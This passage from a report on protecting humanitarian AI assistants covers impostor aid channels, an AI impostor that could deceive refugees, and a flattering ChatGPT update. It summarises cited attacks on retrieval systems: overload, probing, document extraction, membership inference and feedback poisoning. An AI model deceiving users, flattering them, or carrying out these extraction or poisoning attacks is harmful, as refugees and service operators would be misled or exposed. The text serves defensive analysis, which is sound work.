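UNHCR sent both warnings over WhatsApp, which the scammers also use, so refugees have to trust that a warning really came from UNHCR before it can help them. The most useful part of the July warning avoids this problem by reminding people that resettlement and all humanitarian aid are free. They can then reject any request for payment without working out who sent it, even if it comes from a corrupt employee with a genuine account.

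No such rule exists for directions, because neither true nor false road notices include a request for money or a card number.

### Did the Home Front Command messages copy the service or discredit it?

The false messages that circulated in Israel in June and November 2026 told people to distrust a genuine service. The Israeli news site ynet quoted the first message on 14 June in *Cyber Directorate warns of fake message* (ynet, 2026). The message claimed that the radio station Reshet Bet had warned listeners not to tap a message about updating the Home Front Command's app, because it was an "Iranian cyberattack". The National Cyber Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, said the warning was fake and could cause needless panic.

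A nearly identical message spread on WhatsApp in November. *Urgent message from the Cyber Directorate* (Berger, 2026) quotes it in full, including a request to pass it on. The sender relied on a radio station's authority and did not pose as the Command. *Take note* (Srugim, 2026) described the June messages as impersonating the Command, but the wording that ynet published the same evening does not support this.

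Neither message has a known author. Each may have come from a hostile agent, or from a worried person who half remembered the forged texts from the spring, which had worked in the same way. Gallagher (2026), in *Hackers Pose as IDF to Sneak Spyware Onto Israelis' Phones*, reports that the spyware was probably linked to Arid Viper, a group known for spying on Israeli soldiers and on people in Egypt and Palestine. Apart from its claim about Iran, the June message resembled a warning that would have been sound in March.

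The timing made the message more dangerous. On 8 June, *Yellow, red, green* (Ganot, 2026) reported that the Command was introducing new colours and sounds to distinguish a preliminary warning, an order to enter a shelter and the all-clear, in an update that people had to install manually. Six days later, the message told them that such an update was an attack. Anyone who believed it might have kept the old version, although nobody has published figures on whether this happened.

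The hoax partly matched the Directorate's own advice, which was to update apps only through official app stores and never through links in messages. Someone who ignored the link and then opened the app store would have been safe. The harmful part of the hoax was its suggestion that the update itself was hostile.

On 24 November, the Directorate issued another warning. *Urgent warning from the National Cyber Directorate* (Harari, 2026) describes a wave of WhatsApp and text messages that appeared to come from the police and the tax authority and led to malicious apps or sites that stole card details. In just over two weeks, the same agency had told Israelis that one warning about a malicious link was false and that other malicious links were real. Both statements were correct, but a busy person could easily mix them up.

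Discrediting a real channel can do as much harm as copying it, because a person who ignores a true evacuation order may be in as much danger as one who follows a false order. It can also affect more people, since a fake bot misleads only those who contact it, while a rumour that the real bot is compromised can affect everyone who uses the real one. Platforms have no fake account to remove, and people who believe the rumour no longer trust the service that should correct it.

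Impostors can deceive an organization's followers and damage its reputation at the same time. According to ArmyInform's *Cheap tricks* (2025), the DIU accused Russian propagandists of imitating the channels of its Timur Special Unit to mislead would-be volunteers and discredit the agency. Even a purely criminal copy can damage the reputation of the organization it imitates, since someone robbed by a fake ACTED bot may avoid the real ACTED afterwards.

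A crisis assistant would be an easy target for this kind of rumour. Someone would only have to claim that it passes users' locations to one of the armies, and the operator would find that hard to disprove if the service kept records of users' questions. A clumsy warning from the operator, such as "Beware of fake bots", could make matters worse by giving people a reason to avoid every bot, including the real one, unless the same sentence tells them where to find the real one.

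### What would a fluent AI impostor change?

The fake ACTED bot led people through fixed questions. If a woman had asked whether she still qualified while her husband was abroad, it probably could not have answered, and she might have become suspicious. An impostor that used a language model could answer her in her own language and then ask where her husband was.

People already carry out this kind of impersonation by hand. The SSU's *'The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor'* describes how Russian recruiters begin with an ordinary message and build trust by posing as an employer, a volunteer or a police officer. In 2026 alone, the SSU and the National Police uncovered dozens of recruitment attempts in which Russian operatives posed as Ukrainian law enforcement officers.

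If 5,000 people write to a false aid account and each conversation takes a person 20 minutes, answering them all would take about 1,670 hours, or a month's work for ten people. A language model could hold all these conversations at once for very little money, so an impostor would no longer need to choose only the most promising victims.

Personal questions would also seem less suspicious in a conversation than on a form. A good adviser has to ask how many people are travelling, whether any are men of military age and where they are now, all of which an armed group would also want to know.

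Impostors can also exploit gaps in the languages an agency publishes in. The false Red Cross channel attracted readers by translating news that the society did not publish in Russian. With a language model, an impostor could do this in every language that an agency has left out, and in some of those languages the fake might be the only "official" channel. A language model would also let impostors easily avoid the spelling mistakes that people rely on as clues. After the hack of Ukraine's air-alert app, some commentators cited in i24NEWS's *False Alert* (2026) took the badly spelt English in the notifications as a sign that private individuals were responsible.

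The most worrying possibility is an impostor that is nearly always right. The fake rocket app kept its users by giving them real alerts. An AI impostor could use an agency's own published articles to answer questions about clinics and permits, and give a false answer about only one road. A cautious user who tested it with a question she could already answer would be reassured.

But AI would not help every impostor. A thief who wants card details needs only a short form, and a longer conversation gives the victim more time to have doubts. A language model may also refuse the task or contradict itself, and a commercial provider may keep records that investigators can request. Recruiters and traffickers have more to gain, because they need to win a person's trust and learn about their life.

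All of this is inference, because the cases from 2025 and 2026 described here involved human operatives, cloned channels, mass messages and a spyware app. AI-run impostors would also be hard to count, since victims usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the replies and may report either as an ordinary scam.

### Checking a channel

Agencies often tell people to look for a verification mark. The Ukrainian Red Cross points to the blue tick beside its accounts, and the DIU to a blue or green one. But fraudsters copy these marks too, Ukraine's state communications security service warned in UNN's *Scammers steal funds through fake Telegram bots*. Someone who has never seen a real tick, or whose screen is cracked, may not notice the difference.

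Even a real tick only identifies an account, not who is controlling it at that moment. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps* that she received several false notifications when hackers took over the air-alert app on 1 November. They appeared genuine and even used the app's familiar voice. Conversely, the text of a forwarded message may be real, but the message doesn't carry the original account's tick.

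Official lists of genuine links are more reliable than lists of fakes or spelling rules. The DIU keeps the address of its bot on its website, and Andreikovets, in *The chatbots of GUR, SBU and the Ministry of Digital Transformation*, mentions a government site where people can check Ukrainian bots. A ninth copy of the DIU's bot would not have appeared on the list of eight fakes, and the SSU's advice to look for extra letters, symbols or underscores would not catch a capital "I" in place of an "l".

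A list helps only people who can open it safely, and search results or videos may lead to a fake one. Silent Push found a YouTube channel that had reposted a genuine CIA video about how to contact the agency, with the impostors' address in the description. In an occupied town, visiting the DIU's website could be dangerous if the visit stays in the history of a shared phone. Someone who has only a screenshot has no link to compare with the list.

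Platforms can take down fake accounts, but they sometimes remove genuine ones instead. ITC.ua, citing the DIU, reported that Telegram blocked several genuine Ukrainian bots on 28 April 2024, including the Main Intelligence Bot, while Russian imitations kept running. A few days earlier, Telegram's owner, Pavel Durov, had repeated that the app would ban bots that collected coordinates for attacks. A military reporting bot might well appear to do this.

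The DIU responded by urging people not to use any Telegram bots. Several of the genuine bots were back the next day, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024), but anyone who had seen only the first announcement would have kept avoiding them. Anyone who had searched for a replacement during the outage could have found a fake. Even successful takedowns do not retrieve stolen data or delete copies of a message that people have already forwarded.

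Confirming a message through a separate channel is the strongest of these checks. UNHCR's warning in Lebanon gives a telephone number for people who are unsure about a message, and Israel's Cyber Directorate runs a hotline. After the Ukrainian app was hacked, the air force told the public within 15 minutes that the alerts were false, i24NEWS reports. The national warning system and Kyiv's separate city app were still working, so residents could check the alerts against them.

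The channel used to check a message has to be independent of the one that delivered it. A forged flyer can carry a forged telephone number, and a volunteer who vouches for the flyer may be part of the fraud. Refugees are safer calling a number printed on a registration card or posted on the wall of a clinic they have visited. Even then, hotlines have opening hours, queues and a limited choice of languages, and callers can't reach them when the local phone mast is down.

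Calling is harder than reading on a shared phone, because a woman who borrows one may have to ask her question aloud in front of its owner. If the owner is the smuggler who promised to take her across the border, she can't safely ask whether he is lying.

Agencies can help people who receive only forwarded text by putting the essential facts in the message itself, including a date, a place and a reminder that aid is free. An impostor can copy the other facts, but one who wants to charge for aid has to leave out the reminder that it is free.

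But checking the channel only shows who sent the message. The appeal for civilians to leave El Fasher for Qarni would have passed all these checks, because it really came from the officials named in it.

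## What can coordinated queries do to a service?

An attacker can use coordinated queries to overload a service or its staff, learn where it fails, extract information about its documents or users, and corrupt anything that learns from queries or feedback.

There is little evidence from real humanitarian services. Researchers have tested most of these effects on research datasets and small open models, which anyone can download. Defences against these effects have also had little attention. Of the 56 defence papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, only two deal with effects that build up over many queries.

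### Overloading the service or its staff

Anyone who can send messages to an assistant can try to overload it with requests designed to produce very long answers, but this method works poorly. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested it on a small model running on one graphics card. When 50% to 75% of the requests were hostile, other users waited only 3% to 6% longer for the first word of a reply, because modern server software admits a new request as soon as any other finishes.

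The researchers did much more damage by filling the server's memory, which holds every unfinished reply. Once it was full, new requests queued, and at worst the wait for the first word was 75 to 742 times its normal length, depending on the test. If a reply normally starts after half a second, that is a wait of 38 seconds to about six minutes.

This result matters most to an agency that runs a model on its own server. An agency that rents one from a large company shares far more computing power and would probably run out of money before computing power. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) calls this economic denial of service, because every request triggers costly computation. If each reply cost one cent, for example, the 2,000 dollars of credit behind Cole's prototype would pay for 200,000 replies. One fake question per second would use up the credit in a little over two days.

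Operators can limit how often each user sends requests, but *ThinkTrap* (2025) points out that such limits still let through slow, steady streams of them. *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one planted document can raise a service's costs through its users' routine questions, so a rising bill doesn't prove that users are hostile.

Coordinated queries may use up a service's staff time before its budget. If a moderator needs three minutes to check each reply, 500 fake questions create 25 hours of work.

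Shafran and colleagues used a "blocker" document to silence a system on one question. For this attack, someone must be able to add a document to the collection and edit it, as well as send queries. Their main method can take about 32,000 queries to adjust the document, which gives an alert operator a good chance of noticing. Models with higher safety scores tended to be more vulnerable, which makes sense because the attack exploits their readiness to refuse.

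Overloading a service does little harm if people can still get the essential facts without the model, for example from a plain web page or a recorded telephone message.

### Learning where the service fails

An attacker can find an assistant's weak points just by asking questions and reading the answers. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) classifies attackers by whether they can see inside the system and whether they already know some of its data. An "unaware observer" has neither advantage, while an "aware observer" knows some of the documents but can't see inside. When an agency publishes its advice online, anyone who reads it becomes an aware observer and can check each of the assistant's answers against the article behind it.

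Attackers can use coordinated queries to do harm without changing the system. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer to a question 1% of the time. An attacker who asks it 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting that answer at least once. The attacker can then publish a genuine screenshot to discredit the service, or encourage people to ask in the wording and language that produced the mistake. CivilNet's journalists collected 504 answers for their audit, so a small team can probe on this scale.

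Limiting how many questions each user can ask would hardly help, since 300 questions from 30 phones is only ten per phone, no more than a worried family might send. Probing fails when there is nothing useful to find, so operators need to ask the same questions first, repeatedly and in every language they offer, and correct any errors they find.

### Copying out the collection

An attacker can copy a service's private document collection (knowledge extraction) with a large but practical number of queries. In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) built five test systems, each with 1,000 documents and a small open model. Their attack recovered 68.5% to 96.9% of the documents within 1,000 to 2,000 queries. They counted a document as recovered if the copy overlapped substantially with the original, so some copies were incomplete.

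The researchers then added a moderation program that checked both questions and answers. The attack still recovered 50.7% to 96.3% of the documents. On one system, the program blocked 41% of the queries, but the attacker obtained half the documents.

An attacker may not need exact copies of documents. Someone hunting a woman who has fled, for example, could find her as easily from a paraphrase of her address as from a copy. Coşğun and colleagues also tested RAGCrawler, an earlier attack that gathers facts from ordinary answers. It reproduced no more than 1% of the documents in any system, but its useful answers drew on 38% to 84% of them.

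*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction attacks and four defences. A filter for suspicious queries stopped most attacks that openly asked for copies of documents, but missed one that used ordinary-looking questions. The best protection was a relevance threshold, which makes the system ignore documents that match a question only weakly, but a strict threshold also hid documents that genuine users needed.

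In one study, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini copied more of their sources on command than two small open models did, probably because the GPT models follow instructions better. Tests on small models therefore don't necessarily exaggerate the risk. Arzanipour and colleagues report that telling a model not to copy its sources helps only marginally.

Extraction matters only if the collection holds something private, such as case notes, staff telephone numbers or the address of a women's shelter. Users' past conversations are just as exposed if the assistant can search them when answering someone else. The surest defence is to give the assistant no access to such material.

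### Finding out whether a document is there

Membership inference means working out whether a particular document is in the collection. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen, 2024) reports an early test on RAG systems. Even a yes or no answer can be dangerous. For example, a militia that seizes a villager's draft letter accusing one of its commanders may want to know whether the letter reached an aid agency.

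Arzanipour and colleagues define the attack as a guessing game. A referee flips a fair coin and picks a document from the collection if it lands heads, or from outside it if tails. The attacker sends the system a question, sees the answer and the document, and guesses how the coin landed. The system keeps membership private if, for every document, no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance:

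|P(correct guess) − ½| ≤ δ, where δ is negligibly small.

The paper proposes adding random noise to the system's relevance scores as a remedy, but does not test this. The noise would reduce any single document's influence on which documents the system retrieves, making it harder for an attacker to detect that document. But that reduced influence would be a serious drawback in a crisis assistant, where one new road notice sometimes ought to decide the answer.

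Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, tested how well membership inference works. For each of three datasets, they took 1,000 documents from the collection and 1,000 from outside it, asked five ordinary-looking questions about each, and checked whether the answers followed from the document. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a document from the collection scores higher than one from outside; random guessing would give 0.5. Across four open models, the AUC ranged from 0.757 to 0.991. A defence that adds noise to the model's output lowered the highest AUC only to 0.916.

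The attacker must already hold the document, so this method cannot discover unknown ones. It also fails if the system doesn't retrieve the document. When the researchers switched retrieval off, the results fell to roughly chance. They did not test any commercial systems.

### Can false feedback teach an assistant falsehoods?

The classic case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users coordinated to make it post racist abuse. Some of the posts only repeated what users had told Tay to repeat, so the case is weaker evidence of corrupted learning than its reputation suggests.

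Today's chatbots don't usually retrain themselves during a conversation, but developers may later train them on saved conversations and on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The closest recent equivalent to Tay was an accident rather than a coordinated attack. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, and later said that its use of these ratings had contributed to the problem. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives a smaller example, also uncoordinated, from real chat logs, in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules.

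Deliberate manipulation has worked in the laboratory. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an ordinary user who could only write questions and rate answers, and who gave false answers high ratings. They trained a small open model on 200 examples from this user and 1,800 ordinary ones. In multiple-choice tests, the share of false answers about imaginary creatures rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%.

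Having many honest users may not weaken the attack much. In a test with false financial news, 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the hostile examples.

The model was much harder to corrupt on open-ended questions, which are the kind people ask a crisis assistant. Moderate volumes of false facts had no effect on its answers to them. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were hostile, only 16% of these answers were false.

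This attack cannot work on a system that learns nothing from its users. An agency that never trains its own model should still ask whether its supplier trains on the agency's conversations. The attack can also succeed without any machine learning if staff act on the false feedback, for example if a few dozen hostile ratings persuade an editor to withdraw a correct article about a clinic.

### Why query logs are a target

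A log of users' questions can reveal where people plan to gather. Suppose three people a day normally ask about a certain river crossing. One evening, 60 people ask whether it will be open at dawn, where to wait and whether the boats take babies. Anyone who reads the log can infer that a crowd will be at the crossing the next morning. An armed group could attack the crowd, or a trafficker could send a van. Neither would need names, so removing them from the log does little to protect the people there.

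An outsider would normally need a staff password, a seized laptop, a compromised supplier or a legal order to read the log. But a service can accidentally reveal the same pattern of questions, for example through a public map of common questions or suggested questions based on what other people have just asked. An attacker could read those suggestions by using the service normally. This is an inference, not a documented attack on a humanitarian assistant.

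Thieves can't steal query logs that the operator has already deleted, but the operator needs some record of queries to notice an attack. One compromise is to delete the text of questions quickly and keep only rough counts, although in a small village even a rough count could reveal that people are about to leave.

### When a detector blocks people who need help

Suppose a service receives 50,000 genuine and 500 hostile queries, and its detector flags 95% of the hostile ones and 2% of the genuine ones. The detector flags 475 hostile queries and 1,000 genuine ones. If the service blocks every flagged query, about two-thirds of the blocked queries come from people seeking help, and 25 hostile queries still get through.

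This happens because genuine queries outnumber hostile ones by a hundred to one. For at least half of the blocked queries to be hostile, the detector would have to flag no more than 0.95% of genuine queries.

Those rates are invented, and real detectors can do much worse. Nguyen and colleagues tested two detectors against their own membership inference questions. One used GPT-4 to judge each query, and the other, Mirabel, looks for queries unusually similar to a single document. The table applies some of the rates they measured to the same 50,500 queries.

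| Detector | Hostile queries flagged | Genuine queries flagged | Genuine share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative detector | 475 | 1,000 | 68% |
| GPT-4, at its rates on the NFCorpus dataset | about 30 | 1,650 | 98% |
| Mirabel, at its rates on the TREC-COVID dataset | 227 | 25,900 | 99% |

Nguyen and colleagues wrote their hostile questions to look ordinary, so a crude flood of queries should be easier to catch. But Mirabel's weakness would matter in a crisis, when hundreds of people may ask about the town's only open shelter and the collection has one article about it.

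The people a detector wrongly flags may also be those in the worst conditions. Forty people sharing one phone in a basement look like a single account sending too many messages. If such cases raised the share of genuine queries flagged from 2% to 5%, the illustrative detector would flag 2,500 genuine queries, which would make up 84% of all the queries it blocked.

It would be safer to respond to a flag with something milder than a block, such as a prewritten answer that takes almost no computing power to send. Someone looking for a shelter would still get its address, and an attacker would use up very little of the service's computing capacity.

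## How does rumour tracking work, and can it protect an AI service?

A prewritten answer about a shelter is only useful if somebody has recently checked that the shelter is open. Aid agencies did this kind of checking through rumour tracking before they had AI assistants. Internews, a nonprofit that supports local news and information services, developed one widely used method in Liberia in 2014, during the Ebola epidemic. Some infected people were avoiding treatment centres at the time because of rumours that the centres spread the disease.

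*Managing Misinformation in a Humanitarian Context* (Fluck, 2019) divides rumour tracking into four functions: recording which rumours are circulating, checking them, returning accurate answers, and passing the community's concerns to aid agencies.

### One border rumour, from the camp to the bulletin

Suppose people in a refugee camp start saying that the nearest border crossing has closed and only those who pay can get through. The roles and time limits in this invented example come from Fluck's how-to guide.

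At noon on Monday, a community correspondent, usually someone from the refugees' own community, talks to a woman outside her tent. The correspondent asks open questions, such as whether she has heard anything she isn't sure is true, and writes down what she says about the border in her own language, as close to word for word as possible. The correspondent also notes her gender, age range and location. Normally no other details are taken, but the woman wants a personal reply, so the correspondent adds her phone number.

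Correspondents collect reports every day and upload them when they return to the office. That afternoon, a data analyst labels the new entries and judges how urgent each one is by how likely people are to believe the rumour and how much harm it could do. The number of people repeating it matters less. In Greece, Internews staff concluded that one refugee saying the Bulgarian border was open could send hundreds of people running towards it.

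On Tuesday morning, a fact-checker checks the claim with at least two reliable sources. The border authority says the crossing is open. An aid worker at the gate says guards have been closing it at two every afternoon since Saturday, and that men outside are selling places in the queue. The fact-checker has to consider what each source might want to leave out, then goes back to the authority, which confirms the new hours.

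The woman should have her answer within 24 hours, by noon on Tuesday. It gives the date, the opening hours, the official fee (none), and a place to ask again before she travels. Correspondents repeat the answer on their rounds, and a designer puts it in Friday's bulletin, though the hours may have changed again by then.

Later that week, a humanitarian liaison officer tells aid agencies at a coordination meeting that families are sleeping outside the gate and that strangers are charging them money. The agencies can then send water or complain to the authority. They might not have heard about either problem if staff had only marked the rumour as false.

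### Why a rumour may be true

A rumour is an unverified claim, and some rumours turn out to be true. In Greece, one rumour was that migrants had to pay a fee to report a crime to the police. Most foreign aid workers dismissed it because the police in their own countries didn't charge one. Fluck reports that it was true, and that it made migrants less likely to report crimes against them.

Agencies can also cause rumours. In South Sudan, an organisation replaced half of a camp's food ration with vouchers because people had complained about what the rations lacked, but it did not clearly explain the change. According to Fluck, people feared that the food had run out or that somebody wanted to force them to leave, and violent demonstrations followed. The rumours were wrong about the organisation's motive, but they showed that it had not explained that motive clearly.

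An AI assistant that treated every recorded rumour as disinformation would make some answers worse. For example, it would have wrongly told migrants in Greece that reporting a crime was free.

### What have rumour trackers achieved?

In Liberia, Internews and its partners built a network of 2,500 health workers, religious leaders, journalists and others who could text in the rumours they heard. Staff analysed the messages and sent out one weekly newsletter for aid workers and another for local media.

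The Greek project, News That Moves, ran from September 2015 to May 2017. Its website had about 20,000 readers a month, and its Facebook pages in Arabic and Farsi had more than 55,000 followers when it closed. But staff could visit each camp only every few weeks, and people who couldn't read depended heavily on those visits. The audience figures measure how many people the project reached, but not whether anyone avoided a dangerous journey because of it.

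*Real-Time Tracking of COVID-19 Rumors Using Community-Based Methods in Côte d'Ivoire* (Tibbels, Dosso and colleagues, 2021), a peer-reviewed paper, describes a pilot in which 20 trained volunteers and the operators of national health hotlines submitted 1,757 rumours in six months. The volunteers sent in 70% of them, mostly by WhatsApp.

Every three days, data managers read the new submissions and looked for recurring beliefs, for example that masks were spreading the virus. They asked whether anyone had checked each belief and found it false, and whether it could lead to injury, keep people from health services, reduce trust in health workers or stigmatise patients. From 1,757 submissions, they drew up a list of 20 beliefs. Health officials, who discussed the findings every week, could prepare one answer for each belief rather than one for each submission.

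This shows that a small team can collect and sort rumours quickly, but not that fewer people believed them. Grouping rumours would also save less work in a war because, while one answer about masks can serve a whole country for months, each road needs a separate answer that may change within hours.

An agency can track rumours without setting up a separate project. UNHCR's *Rumour tracking*, a page in its Information Integrity Toolkit, suggests adding the work to an existing complaints system or a community's social media page. It advises staff to decide in advance which rumours to cover, since they can't police the whole internet, and to involve displaced people, their hosts, partner organisations and, where appropriate, the authorities. The operator of a crisis assistant could sensibly start with the subjects where a wrong answer would be most dangerous.

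### The Sudan pilot

CDAC Network and the technology company Valent began piloting a different kind of tracking in Sudan in August 2025. Internews starts with what people say, whereas Valent's AI model looks at how social media accounts behave to find inauthentic networks, which are groups of fake or automated accounts that work together to spread a message. The pilot focuses on these patterns and does not fact-check individual posts, according to CDAC Network's *Strengthening Sudan’s information environment with AI*.

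Valent passes the model's results to CDAC Network, which works out what they could mean for aid workers and civilians in a particular place. Members of Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, the local volunteer groups that run much of the aid, compare this analysis with what is happening around them. CDAC Network reports that some of these members helped design the tools at a workshop in Kampala in October 2025.

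CDAC Network's *Flooding the zone* (2026) reports that the model mapped inauthentic networks and the narratives they were promoting, and that its findings "generally" matched what local responders and international partners knew. This is encouraging, but without an error rate it is hard to tell how often the model was wrong. The people checking the findings also couldn't see how the model had reached them, and humanitarian staff struggled to understand the method.

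The model could recognise patterns within a predefined set of networks but could not assess authenticity outside them. If a new Facebook page accuses a kitchen of feeding soldiers, the page may be fake even if the model gives no warning. The model also could not measure how far a narrative had spread beyond those networks or how it had affected people.

CDAC Network's *Tipsheet* warns that inauthentic networks also use bots to promote real posts about real events, and that a burst of activity from abroad may come from the diaspora. Detecting a network is therefore a good reason for someone to check a claim, but it doesn't establish whether the claim is true.

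People on the ground still have to do the checking, and in Sudan they often have very poor internet connections. Besides detecting manipulation, CDAC Network recommends paying for satellite internet access and supporting trusted local media.

### How could checked rumours feed an assistant?

Rumour trackers already supply other information services. News That Moves sent its updates to an app for Red Cross volunteers and to a website run by the IRC and Mercy Corps, the charities behind Signpost. But none of the projects described here fed its results to an AI assistant, so the uses below are proposals.

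There is a good case for trying rumour tracking, because general chatbots rarely cite local sources. Hezron Ochiel's analysis, published by allAfrica (2026), examined 1,083 citations in four chatbots' answers to humanitarian questions about ten African countries. Only 5.5% came from organisations based in the country concerned, while 68.8% came from UN agencies or other multilateral bodies. These figures don't show that the answers were wrong, and UN agencies may get their information from local groups. But news of a local change, such as a border crossing closing earlier, is unlikely to appear first in a UN report.

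An operator could use a rumour log in four ways:

- **Warnings of new claims.** When correspondents start hearing that a crossing has closed, staff can have the assistant pass questions about it to a person until somebody has checked. Reports may also reveal spoofed channels. In Côte d'Ivoire, hotline operators flagged financial scams for immediate follow-up, and a fake aid bot could come to light in the same way.
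- **Dated corrections.** Fluck advises putting a date on every poster so that readers can tell when it may be out of date. Each correction in a knowledge base needs one too, along with the sources that confirmed it. Software can then stop using it after a set time.
- **Test questions.** The log records what people ask in their own words and languages. Staff can put the same questions to the assistant every day and look for wrong answers, which is more realistic than testing it with questions they wrote themselves in English.
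- **Lists of unanswered needs.** A Syrian man in Greece told News That Moves that his family had a date for their asylum appointment but that nobody had told them where it was. An assistant can't retrieve an address that no one has published, so somebody has to get it from the asylum office.

The rumour log should stay out of the knowledge base. It contains unverified claims by design, and because they are in people's own words, they may match a user's question more closely than the official correction does. A search for "is the crossing closed?" could easily return a rumour that it is closed.

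Bulletins that print a rumour above its correction carry a similar risk. If the software splits the page between the two, it may retrieve the rumour without the correction. Even when a model has the whole page, it can drop a "not", as ChatGPT did with the City of Vienna's advice on identity cards. It would be safer to give the assistant a plain statement that makes sense by itself, such as "On Tuesday 3 March, the crossing was open from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m."

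These measures would mainly help against poisoned sources and spoofed channels. They would do little to stop coordinated queries from overloading a service.

### Delay, silence and repetition

Checking takes time, and people make decisions while they wait. IFRC's *Truth, trust and resilience in the humanitarian sector* (2026), a chapter of the *World Disasters Report*, summarises a July 2025 workshop on AI and harmful information. The workshop concluded that excessive checking delays communication and leaves gaps that harmful content can fill. It also concluded that "silence is not neutral", because the absence of reliable information can itself do harm.

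Fluck puts more weight on the danger of being wrong, advising in the how-to guide that it is better to publish accurate information a little late than to rush out something incorrect, because one questionable answer can make people doubt all the others. Both positions are based on practitioners' experience, and neither source measures how much harm delay or error causes.

How long an agency can wait depends on the claim. A rule about asylum applications will probably still be the same tomorrow, so staff can take a day to check it. For a claim about a road, it may be better to publish an interim answer that gives the last confirmed information, when it was confirmed and when the next update will come. The IFRC workshop's call for early and transparent communication supports this approach, though it doesn't prescribe such a message.

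But an interim answer has risks. If an agency announces that it is looking into reports of a closed crossing, some people will hear only that the crossing is closed, and may stay in a town they should leave. Fluck warns that even a denial can spread a rumour further. If few people have heard a rumour that the government is poisoning the water, an official denial may make it seem more credible to people who distrust the government.

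For audio programmes that people hear in passing, Fluck therefore recommends leaving out the rumour and answering the question behind it. An assistant has an advantage because it can privately correct a claim for someone who has already heard it. It would lose that advantage if it showed every user the suggested question "Is the water poisoned?"

### Poisoned logs and exposed informants

An attacker could submit false reports to a rumour log. This is an inference, as none of these projects reports such an attack. A false entry does no direct harm if staff check it before sharing it, but it wastes their time and can distort their view of what worries people.

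Judging by the Côte d'Ivoire figures, this could be easy. Each volunteer sent in about 60 rumours over the six months, or one every three days. A single hostile volunteer who sent ten a day would have submitted more than everybody else combined. Staff would notice that, but they might miss one well-chosen lie. The advice to put dangerous rumours first, however few people have reported them, is sensible, but it can send one alarming report straight to the top of the list.

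Automatically warning users about every new claim in the log would make the problem worse, because an attacker could get a false warning into the assistant's answers without deceiving a fact-checker. New claims should therefore go to staff first. Staff also need to find out where their sources got their information, because two officials who are relying on the same Telegram post count as one source.

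People who report rumours honestly may put themselves in danger. Fluck notes that in an armed conflict, people can become targets just for being interviewed. Internews advises its teams to collect as few personal details as possible and to protect the database with a password, but the teams can't reply to someone individually without keeping a phone number or address. In Côte d'Ivoire, contributors removed identifying details from each rumour before submitting it in an individual WhatsApp thread, which also kept rumours from spreading among them.

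Removing names may not be enough to hide people's identities. The Greek project recorded each person's ethnicity, age and camp, and Internews published a cleaned version of the data. In a camp with only a few Congolese residents, those three details might identify someone who had complained about the guards. Leaving out the camp would protect that person better but make a report about local conditions much less useful. This risk is another reason to keep the log out of the knowledge base.

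## Which defences for retrieval systems work, and what do they cost?

Fact-checkers can establish that a border crossing closes at two, but an assistant will pass this on only if it retrieves their notice and not a false one. Of the defences researchers have tested, controlling which documents enter the knowledge base takes the fewest resources. Programs that filter documents after retrieval have also worked well against known attacks in the laboratory, but most need several genuine documents on the subject, and in a crisis there may be only one.

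### Approved sources and signed updates

An operator can keep a manifest, which lists every approved document and its hash. A hash is a short code computed from the document's text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. The software ignores passages from any document that isn't in the manifest, however convincing they are.

He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested defences on a system that answers questions about UK building rules. For each of 150 questions, He planted five passages with a wrong value, such as the wrong width for an escape stair. With no defence, the system gave the planted value for 33 questions (22%). He then tried every combination of three defences: a manifest, a check against a table of known facts, and a program that compares each answer with the evidence it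 cites.

Six of the seven combinations met the target He had set in advance. But every combination with the evidence checker met it by refusing 69% to 80% of the questions under attack, and accuracy without an attack fell by up to 74 percentage points. The manifest alone caused no measurable loss of accuracy, although a version that handled part of the retrieval differently lost 32 points. An assistant that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero, so this rate means little unless researchers also report refusals and accuracy without an attack.

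A manifest shows whether a document has been registered, not whether it is true, so a system that relies on one treats a genuine new notice like a forgery until someone registers it. If a road closes at ten and staff register the closure at noon, the assistant may keep recommending the road for those two hours.

He tested this problem by leaving a genuine amendment off the manifest. Accuracy did not fall, but only because the amendment's content got past the filter. The system also stored facts from its documents in a graph, and the amendment's wording reached the model through the graph in 14 of 16 measurable cases. Planted text got through the same way. Operators should therefore check documents before the software indexes them, because afterwards their content may be stored in places that the filter doesn't inspect.

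Digital signatures could shorten the delay. A partner organisation signs each update with a secret key, and the assistant's software checks the signature and admits the update automatically if it is valid. Someone who hacked the partner's website but did not have the key could not add a false notice. Signatures would have helped against the invented amendment notices planted by He, which the undefended system repeated in all 18 answers. Xu and colleagues list a research system, Proof-Carrying Answers, that extends the idea by cryptographically tying each answer to its evidence.

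But a signature, like a verified account, only proves who sent a document, so the appeal to leave El Fasher for Qarni could have carried a valid signature. Signing also favours large partners. A volunteer group that shares one phone may have nobody to manage a signing key, and an assistant that accepts only signed updates would lose reports from the people closest to the road.

Expiry dates protect users from old notices, whether or not an attacker is involved, but somebody has to renew the notices that still apply. Suppose an assistant holds 200 road notices that each expire after 12 hours, and checking one takes five minutes. Keeping them all current would take about 33 staff hours a day. If staff fall behind, the assistant will have no answer for some roads.

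Even a well-resourced government can neglect this kind of upkeep. *The National Data Library* (Lanman and Panayotova, 2026) reports that over 30% of links in the UK government's data catalogue were broken before a recent clean-up, which removed 60,818 of them and repaired others, cutting the share to about 7%.

### Blocking sites by address

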